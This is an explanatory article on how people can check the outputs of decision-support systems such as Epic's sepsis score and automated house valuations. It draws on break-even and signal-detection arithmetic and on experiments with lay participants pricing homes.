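# Human oversight of decision-support systems in medicine, lending and housing valuation: what users can meaningfully check

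## What the systems produce and what a user can check

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to predict which patients are about to deteriorate, and lenders use them to predict which borrowers will default. Home buyers, banks and mortgage investors use them to estimate what a house is worth. A person usually reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and some laws now require this. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, knowledge, time and authority to find a wrong output and change the decision. Whether a reviewer can do this depends a good deal on what data the software uses and what it displays. Two widely used products show how much these can vary.

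### A sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The US health-records company Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely sepsis is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations running 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model in August 2025.

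The sepsis model takes its inputs from the patient's electronic record: age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) counts 66 inputs. The model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Every 15 minutes it produces a new number between 0 and 100 for each patient. The hospital chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when the number crosses it.

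Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts, and the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9. About 11% of the encounters that reached that threshold involved sepsis, compared with 3% of all encounters, so a nurse there who took 9 out of 100 to mean "almost no risk" would have been wrong.

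Nurses and physicians are the usual readers. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital used a related Epic score in 2021 and 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted both the nurse and the physician and prompted them to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. It did not require any particular treatment. The patient, who may know things that aren't recorded in any field, did not receive the alert.

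### An automated valuation

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a property's market price from recorded features and past sales. The best-known American example is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for 116 million homes. Its neural network uses county and tax-assessor records and feeds from estate agents' listing services. For a home on the market, Zillow also uses the asking price, the description, comparable homes nearby and the number of days since listing. The model produces a price and a range around it. In Zillow's own example, the estimate is $260,503 and the range is $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13% below the estimate to 18% above.

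Home buyers and sellers can see Zillow's Zestimate for free. A loan officer is more likely to see the output of another automated valuation model (AVM). The mortgage industry increasingly uses these models, according to the FDIC's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, a rule that six US agencies issued in 2024. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have their own AVMs. An appraiser is a professional valuer who can inspect the property and form a separate opinion. Zillow tells users that a Zestimate is no substitute for an appraisal.

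### Five checks

"Reviewing the output" can mean at least five different things, and someone who can easily do one may be unable to do another.

To check the inputs, a user needs to see the values the model used and have access to the actual patient or house. Nurses often have both. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) describes a simpler deterioration score, used in two hospitals, whose vital signs come either from the bedside monitor or from a nurse's typing. A nurse who reads a pulse of 180 on the screen and counts 80 at the wrist has found an input error. Missing data are harder to spot. The system that Dutta and colleagues tested treated an empty field for oxygen delivery as "room air", so a patient whose oxygen mask nobody had recorded was counted as breathing without one. In housing valuation, the owner knows the house,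 while a loan officer has the file but has usually not been inside. The Zestimate does not reflect additions and remodels that the owner never reported, and Zillow invites owners to correct the facts about their home.

A reviewer needs an independent estimate to judge whether an output is plausible. A physician can examine the patient, and an appraiser can look up what similar homes sold for. Both are using domain knowledge, which here means knowledge of medicine or the local market rather than AI. They may also have side information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health professionals' views, clinicians named expertise, intuition and visible cues at the bedside as their advantages over the software. A lay user, someone without professional training in the subject of the decision, has much less to compare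 an output with. A first-time buyer might compare the Zestimate with the asking price, but the asking price is one of the model's inputs, so a match confirms little. Similarly, medication is among the sepsis model's inputs, so a physician who has already started treatment may be looking at a score that the treatment orders helped to raise.

To judge whether a model's reasons are sound, a user needs to know how it got from the inputs to the output, and needs enough domain knowledge to tell a good reason from a bad one. Some scores are simple enough for this. NEWS2, the standard warning score in English hospitals, uses only vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out that NEWS2 omits age, frailty and laboratory results. Staff who know the scoring rules can see both how a total was reached and what it leaves out.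 Nobody can do that by eye with an ensemble of trees and 66 features. Epic gives the full details of its model's development to its customers, the hospitals, but a nurse using the model is unlikely to have read them. Zillow describes its formula as proprietary.

A user also needs to know whether the model was built for the kind of case at hand. The developer knows which cases the training data covered and the user knows the case, but often no one person knows both. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's recommendation to discard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, because such scores had varied widely in the company's own tests. A physician who was never told this has no reason to treat an early score differently from a later one. Zillow leaves foreclosure sales out of its data because they tend to go at a steep discount, and it aims to estimate what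 a home would fetch in an ordinary full-value sale. Someone bidding on a foreclosed house therefore sees an estimate of its ordinary sale price rather than its likely price in foreclosure. A wide published range gives some warning, since it can mean that the home is unusual or that data for the area are thin.

Accuracy over many cases is the only check that even an expert reviewer cannot make from a single case. It requires a large sample of past outputs and their actual outcomes. Zillow's published figures for July 2025 show a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes off it. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers by Firks, gives 1.78% and 7.20% for August 2026. These medians don't show how often large errors occur or how accuracy varies by location. In the 2025 figures, about one in six off-market estimates differed from the sale price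 by more than 20%, and the off-market median error was 4.27% in Las Vegas and 11.37% in Pittsburgh.

Hospitals have to produce comparable figures for themselves. Wong and colleagues found that the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the same score meant different things at the two institutions. Even within one hospital system, the ratio of false to true alerts depends on how they are counted. With the threshold at 25, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. A nurse who sees the alerts one at a time cannot work out either ratio from memory.

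Institutions are responsible for this last check, and they too sometimes lack what they need to do it. The FDIC rule requires lenders to have AVMs tested on random samples. Some commenters on the draft objected that lenders have no control over how AVMs are made and said developers should be responsible for the testing. The agencies kept the responsibility with lenders, taking the view that lenders can get help from vendors.

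Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build this division of labour into their framework for oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. To succeed, each of them must have access to the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and practical means to step in. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

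### Explanations on the screen

Designers have tried to help users make these checks by showing an explanation alongside the output. The main kinds appear below, with invented examples.

| Kind | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weights | The whole calculation | Price = $40,000 + $150 per square foot + $12,000 per bathroom |
| Feature attribution (SHAP is a common method) | How much each input raised or lowered this one prediction | High lactate: +14 points. Normal blood pressure: −5 points |
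| Counterfactual explanation | A change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction | With $4,000 less debt, the model would have recommended approval |
| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | Three nearby houses of the same size, with their sale prices |
| Heatmap | Colour over the parts of an image that most affected the output | A red patch on a head scan where the model detects bleeding |
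| Written reasons | A justification in sentences | "Fever and a rising white-cell count suggest infection" |

Visible weights are only possible with a transparent model, one simple enough to show in full. The other kinds of explanation can accompany models too complex for anyone to take in whole, but they show only part of how the model works. An attribution shows that lactate raised a patient's score, but the user has to judge whether it should have raised that patient's score by that much. The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right, and the reverse, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on how people use AI advice.

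An explanation may be more useful for checking a system's inputs than for checking its reasoning. If a display lists "two bathrooms" among the reasons for a price, the owner of a three-bathroom house can see that the input is wrong, even without knowing whether the model weights bathrooms sensibly.

### Finding errors and feeling informed

Evidence about human review has to show whether reviewers change wrong outputs and leave right ones alone. Reviewers can fail at this in two ways. Overreliance is following a wrong output. False override, which much of the research literature calls under-reliance, is rejecting an output that is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Overreliance can also happen when a reviewer searches carefully but lacks the fact that would expose the error.

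In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants make a decision, see the AI's advice, and may then revise their decision. Researchers can therefore count how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. For house prices, where few estimates are exactly right, the equivalent measure is whether the person's revised figure is closer to the sale price than the model's figure.

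The most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 papers, is the accuracy of final decisions. This cruder measure is misleading because a person who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without finding any errors. Counting how often people agree with the advice is also misleading if nobody records whether the advice was correct. The two-step counts are limited too, because they cover only cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed. They leave out, for example, a sick patient whom both the physician and the score judged to be well.

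Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the system, how useful they find it, and whether they understand it. The answers may matter for other purposes, such as predicting who will keep using a product, but they do not show whether anyone caught a mistake. Trust can rise merely because the software tends to agree with the user, and it can be low in someone who has to follow the output anyway. A buyer may also understand every line of a price explanation without noticing that the floor area is wrong.

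Human oversight can also reassure the people affected by a decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same treatment-planning software, one fully automated and the other with doctors who review each plan. People tend to feel more comfortable with the second hospital, and the article argues that this may be true even if the doctors' review doesn't improve anything.

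Users' dissatisfaction with a system is no better a guide to its accuracy than their satisfaction. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey about a rule-based sepsis alert that displayed the criteria behind each warning. Of the 67 trainee doctors who found the alert or its companion tool unhelpful, 50 complained that it went off for patients who were clearly not septic. They may well have been right, because such alerts produce many false alarms. But the survey did not follow up the patients, so it cannot show which of the warnings that doctors dismissed were false alarms and which were real.

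## What a reviewer can detect in principle

A reviewer who overrides more often will usually catch more errors but also reject more good outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on noisy evidence, describes this trade-off. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the review of AI outputs, separating sensitivity (how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error on given evidence). Two loan officers can be equally good at recognising bad risk scores while one overrides at the first doubt and the other waits until nearly certain.

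A high catch rate proves little by itself. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

### The break-even error rate

Three numbers determine whether review makes a yes-or-no system more accurate. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *h*, the hit rate, be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and let *f*, the false-override rate, be the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Suppose that an override flips the answer, so that "sepsis" becomes "no sepsis". Review then corrects *e* × *h* of all outputs and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f* of them. Accuracy rises only if

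*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

which is the same as saying that *e* must exceed *f* / (*h* + *f*).

A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 10% of right ones improves accuracy only if the system's error rate is above the break-even point of 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs include 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. The reviewer corrects 30 and wrongly overrides 95, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer corrects 120 and wrongly overrides 80, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. When a hospital buys more accurate software, the same reviewer can therefore go from improving accuracy to reducing it.

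Overriding less often would help, but only up to a point. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out the usual measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *h* is the share of wrong outputs overridden, *f* is the share of right outputs overridden, and *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The reviewer above has a *d′* of about 1.5. Someone with the same *d′* who waits for stronger evidence might override only 1% of right outputs, but would then catch only 21% of wrong ones. With a 5% error rate, accuracy would be 95.1%, compared with 95% without a reviewer. To do much better, the reviewer needs more sensitivity, which requires more information, knowledge or time.

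Large errors can be much easier to catch than small ones. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a reviewer who overrides a fixed 10% of correct outputs catches an error of size *b* with probability Φ(*b*√*I* − 1.28), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and *I* is the precision of the reviewer's evidence. By this formula, an appraiser who catches 60% of valuations that are 20% too high would catch 96% of those 40% too high and 30% of those 10% too high.

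Measured rates suggest that many real reviewers fall below break-even. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right. Treating these figures as *h* and *f* gives a break-even error rate of 45%. The AI was wrong in only about 38% of the disagreements, so on average people would have done better by always accepting its answer. In some of the datasets, however, people with advice did beat the AI alone.

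The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how often people overrode a model's correct predictions. In a lie-detection task described in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time, but their own answers were right only 76% of the time. To lose those 14 points, they must have overridden between 16% of the model's correct verdicts, if they caught none of its errors, and 27%, if they caught all of them.

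When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer who catches an error must still find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a wrong suggestion on questions where the model had low confidence gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. If the reviewer with the 60% hit rate replaced wrong answers no better than that, the break-even error rate would rise from 14.3% to about 37%. An appraiser who rightly distrusts a house price estimate also has to produce a closer one, because rejecting the estimate doesn't reveal the correct price.

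### When errors have unequal costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and in medicine that is often the wrong way to count. Suppose that all 1,000 outputs in the 5% example are "no sepsis", that 50 of the patients do have sepsis, and that an override means ordering tests. Let a missed case cost ten times as much as a needless round of tests. The reviewer's 30 catches save 300 units and the 95 false overrides cost 95, so review saves 205 units even though accuracy has fallen by 6.5 points. In general, review pays if

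*e* × *h* × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (cost of a false override).

With these rates, review reduces total costs only if a missed error costs at least 3.2 times as much as a false override. Even then, the saving disappears if the reviewer's time on each of the 1,000 checks costs more than about a fifth of a round of tests.

The harm from each kind of mistake also determines how sure a reviewer should be before overriding. The reviewer should override when the probability that the output is wrong exceeds the harm of a false override divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of accepting a wrong output. For a "no sepsis" output in this example, that threshold is 1/11, or 9%. For an alert it is 10/11, or 91%, because a false override now leaves a sick patient untreated. A nurse who applies both thresholds will rightly override "no sepsis" outputs more readily than alerts.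 *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* describes a similar imbalance in pharmacies, where a false alarm about a pill causes minor disruption but a miss can lead to a dispensing error.

### Why one case cannot refute a probability

A risk score is wrong when it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities do not match how often the outcome occurs. A single patient's outcome can prove a yes-or-no answer wrong but not a risk score of 10%, because one in ten patients who really have that risk will develop the condition.

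To find out how many, let *p*₀ be the predicted risk and *p*₁ the true one. For a two-sided test with 5% significance and 80% power, the approximate number is

*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of rejecting a score that is correct, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting one that is off by the stated amount. For patients scored at 10%, it takes about 86 known outcomes to detect the error if their real risk is 20%, and about 1,860 if it is 12%. A nurse who learned the outcomes of two such patients a week, and kept perfect records, would need ten months to detect the larger error and nearly 18 years to detect the smaller one.

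Reviewers often can't check a prediction against the outcome, because the outcome is missing or has been altered by the decision. Treatment may prevent the sepsis that a score predicted. If a bank rejects a loan applicant, no one can observe whether that person would have repaid. Prediction errors of this kind are found in audits, if at all.

### What a person can add

A person who has information the model lacks can be useful even when the model is more accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether experts use such information. The paper applies it to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the need for admission by adding up points for nine inputs, such as pulse,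 blood pressure and haemoglobin. Patients counted as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions correct | Patients in need who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
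| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians have the lowest accuracy. However, the most accurate rule sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need care, which few hospitals would accept.

The test pairs patients whose nine inputs are identical, swaps the two admission decisions at random, and counts the errors again. It does not measure whether the physicians or the score is more accurate. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and 2 would have removed them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The physicians must therefore have known something else. This may have included whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. No model using only those nine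 inputs could fully replace that knowledge. But the result does not show that the physicians knew much more than the inputs showed. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone.

A person may also add something without extra facts, by seeing differences that the software does not detect. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a class of models, meaning that within the group no model's predictions have more than a slight correlation with the outcome. If a person's judgments correlate with the outcome there, they add something that none of those models can. One test compared eight leading X-ray models of the time with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lung tissue in 500 images. All eight models classified the same 148 patients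 as positive, nearly 30% of the total. The radiologists, who had only the same images, correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition.

The case for review looks weaker under the break-even condition. The published rates imply that the models were right about 106 of the 148 patients. Replacing their answers with a radiologist's would have raised that number to 107 for two of the radiologists and lowered it to 97 for the third, because all three also cleared patients who had the condition. The radiologists' readings contained useful information, but simply letting a radiologist overrule the models would have wasted most of it. The reference answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have slightly favoured the human readers.

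Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, put a number on how much one source could add to another. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and makes the best possible use of whatever information is available. Let *R*(*D*) be that decision-maker's average payoff from seeing only a person's decisions *D*, and let *R*(*D*, *V*) be the payoff from also seeing some further information *V*. The value that *V* adds is

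*R*(*D*, *V*) − *R*(*D*).

Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. To add probabilities, suppose that half of all days are cloudy and that it rains on 50% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. Without looking at the sky, the best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30. Carrying it only on cloudy days reduces the average loss to 17.5, so looking at the sky is worth 12.5. Even a perfectly accurate report on cloud cover is worth nothing to someone who already carries an umbrella on exactly the cloudy days.

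A hospital can use the measure to estimate how much information the model would add to its physicians' judgments and how much the physicians would add to the model's predictions. Guo and colleagues compared five X-ray models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests as the reference, and found that the models and the reports each contained information the other lacked. They also ran an experiment on house prices with lay participants. In their analysis of an earlier study of fake videos, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided judgments about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions carried only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused.

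Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. For someone who has both, any benefit must come from compensating for human limits, for example by drawing a tired physician's attention to a laboratory result already on the screen. The proof does not cover reviewers who cannot otherwise see the inputs, because a display that lists them gives those reviewers new facts.

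### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a physician and a model is reassuring only to the extent that they rely on different evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The physician and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A positive finding from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent positive findings mean an 83.1% chance. But if both findings are based only on the same laboratory result, the chance is still 6.5%. A physician who treats them as independent will be far too confident, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

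The harm from double counting depends on the overlap, the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. Amin and colleagues work this out for a person estimating a quantity, with accuracy measured by average squared error. If the overlap is below one half, the model's advice always helps, even though the person counts some evidence twice. Above one half, the advice makes the person less accurate unless the model is strong enough to make up for the double counting. Suppose the person's own evidence is as precise as what was known beforehand, and the model's evidence is half as precise. Without the advice, the person's error is 0.50. With it, the error falls to 0.43 if the overlap is 20% and rises to 0.53 if the overlap is 80%. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never be less accurate on average for having seen the advice.

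Distrusting the AI can partly offset this mistake. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and adds a trust parameter, which equals 1 when a person does not discount the AI's evidence at all. A more capable model can make people who ignore overlap less accurate once the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust parameter, which is 50% at full trust.

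Kong and colleagues estimated trust at 0.285 from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. That estimate would move the danger point to 86%. Help from the AI raised accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone still did better than the people using it. The best level of trust would have gained them about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. These data are much better evidence of distrust than of double counting, because the overlap was too small to show how well people allowed for it. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), radiologists in an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made both mistakes: they gave AI predictions too little weight and neglected the dependence between those predictions and their own information.

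### Where real reviewers depart from the theory

The ideal decision-maker knows how often the model is wrong, how often the person is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same case. Hardly any real reviewer knows the last of these, although it matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues also used the datasets they analysed to simulate asking a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, to settle each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but sided against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. People tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the software, so a hit rate measured by planting artificial errors in otherwise easy cases may overstate how often reviewers catch real ones.

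The arithmetic also requires agreement on what counts as an error. A default prediction can usually be checked later against whether the borrower repaid. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors that reviewers should catch, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. One lender may consider a set of refusals unfair because approval rates differ between two groups, while another may consider them unfair only if equally creditworthy applicants received different answers. Overriding the same refusal can therefore count as a hit under one standard and a false override under the other.

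*h* and *f* also change over time, although the break-even calculation treats them as fixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged scans at first and 12% by the second year, though some individuals still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all. The falling rate could mean that the radiologists had learned to stop overriding correct alerts, or that they were checking less carefully. The override rate depends on both *h* and *f*, so distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing which of the rejected scans really showed a clot.

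## House-price experiments with lay participants

House prices suit experiments on human review because the sale price serves as the right answer and most adults have some idea of what makes a home expensive. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online, show them a model's estimates, and measure how close their final figures come to the sale prices. But participants can come close without noticing any mistake in the model's estimate. If the estimate is $100,000 too high and a person's own guess is $60,000 too low, averaging the two gives a figure only $20,000 too high. To learn whether people detect errors, experimenters have to include estimates that are wrong for a reason the participants can see.

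### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the maintenance fee.

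In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, one group worked without a model. The other four saw estimates from a model that used either all eight facts or only two, with its weights either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded estimate for every test apartment but one, so these four groups got almost identical advice and differed only in how the screen presented it.

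The two-feature model is about as transparent as a model can be:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula explained 82% of the variance in sale prices. Its weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even when the apartment has too few bedrooms to make another bathroom useful. The table shows the formula's estimates for an ordinary apartment and three odd ones.

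| Apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Model's price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 925 | $1,015,000 | $925,000 |
| Odd, real | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| Odd, invented | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | none |
| Odder, invented | 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | none |

For the 726-square-foot apartment, the three bathrooms add $1,050,000 and the floor area adds $726,000. Subtracting $260,000 leaves $1,516,000, which appeared on the screen as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the estimate would have been $816,000. Because the researchers invented this apartment, nobody can say exactly how wrong the estimate is, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms that take up space in a one-bedroom home.

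Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the sale price of each. They then saw twelve more without learning the prices. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The unusual apartments came last, so that a glaring error by the model would not affect how people treated its predictions for the others.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed the model's predictions better than any other group. On ordinary apartments, however, their own estimates ended up no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although moving closer would have made both groups more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's weights overrelied on it more, staying closer to its inflated price than people who could not see the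 weights.

For the real two-bathroom apartment, showing people the model's weights did not reliably change how far they moved from its price. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people's estimates were closer to the sale price when the weights were hidden, and closer still when people had never seen a model. On ordinary apartments, having a model made people more accurate, though they would have done even better by copying it. They moved away from the model's good estimates and stayed too close to its bad ones.

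Even a perfectly attentive participant could have caught only some of the model's errors. One of the ordinary test apartments, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, sold for $2.53 million, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.97 million. That $560,000 error is slightly larger in dollars than the one on the real two-bathroom apartment, yet none of the eight facts given to participants looks unusual. The apartment may have had a view or an expensive kitchen, which participants could not have known from those facts.

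A second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to bring them near the American median. The pattern was the same, so unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices was probably not the cause. People's reported confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed it no more closely. In the second, reported confidence did not differ either.

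### Did the weights distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people busy with a column of weights and sums may fail to notice that the apartment is peculiar. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final price while looking at their own guess of what the model would predict. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed a very high number, while those who didn't know it had guessed a lower and more sensible one, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

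The third experiment changed the order. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, then saw the apartments again with the model's estimates and their own first figures. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between the first guess and the model's estimate:

weight of advice = |final − first| / |model − first|

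Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1.5 million and settles on $1.15 million has moved halfway toward the model, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, and it did not change reliably when participants were told that the hidden model's estimates came from a human expert. On the unusual apartments, people who could see how the model weighted each feature corrected its estimates about as well this time as people who could not.

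Estimating first therefore seems to help, probably because it makes people look at the apartment before the formula. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing separate experiments. The third experiment also had a shorter practice round, dropped the step of guessing the model's output, and gave people a different number to anchor on.

In a pilot study, people's first guesses were closer to the two-feature model's estimates, which they had not yet seen, when they had already worked with the model on earlier apartments. They had apparently learned to add $350,000 per bathroom. A loan officer who has worked with the same AVM for months may likewise find it hard to make an independent estimate.

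The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and did not ask participants to guess its output. For the two invented apartments, half of the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who did not, as before. With it, both groups corrected the prices more and no longer differed significantly. Anchoring on a guess of the model's output therefore cannot fully explain why people who saw the weights corrected less.

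These results fit the overload account but don't prove it. The message would also have helped people who had noticed the bathrooms but deferred to a formula they understood. And if overload were the cause, people should have missed the oddity more often with eight visible weights than with two, yet the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection. The best evidence for overload comes from the ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, where people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output and priced the apartments less accurately than the other groups that had a model.

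The message also had an advantage over real warnings because it appeared only on apartments the researchers knew to be unusual. Software that flags unusual homes will flag some whose estimates are fine, and the experiment cannot show how people would respond after several false alarms.

Visible weights did help the researchers find the error. They devised the odd apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. With a model too complex to read, they would have needed much more analysis to find such a weakness. Someone who studies a model before a lender adopts it can use the weights in the same way, even if the weights distract a person who has to price one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

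### Photographs the model did not have

In the New York experiments, participants saw the same facts that the eight-feature model used, so they could add only common sense and their own knowledge of apartments. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) gave some participants information that the model did not have. Their model estimated the prices of houses in southern California from the street, city, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and floor area. One group of participants saw only these facts, and another also saw a photograph of the house. All participants knew that the model had not used photographs.

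Each person priced 15 houses, first alone and then with the model's estimate and a range around it. For a three-bedroom house in Lakewood, the estimate was $693,037 and the range was $375,807 to $966,721, wide enough that a photograph could still add useful information. The average errors for the 101 people whose answers the researchers kept were as follows.

| | Person alone | Person with the model | Model alone |
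|---|---|---|---|
| Without photographs | $251,282 | $160,095 | $163,080 |
| With photographs | $200,510 | $148,009 | $163,080 |

People who had both photographs and the model's help estimated house prices more accurately than either people or the model alone, a result called synergy. Their average error was about 9% lower than the model's. Without photographs, people using the model had only a small advantage over the model alone, which could easily have been due to chance.

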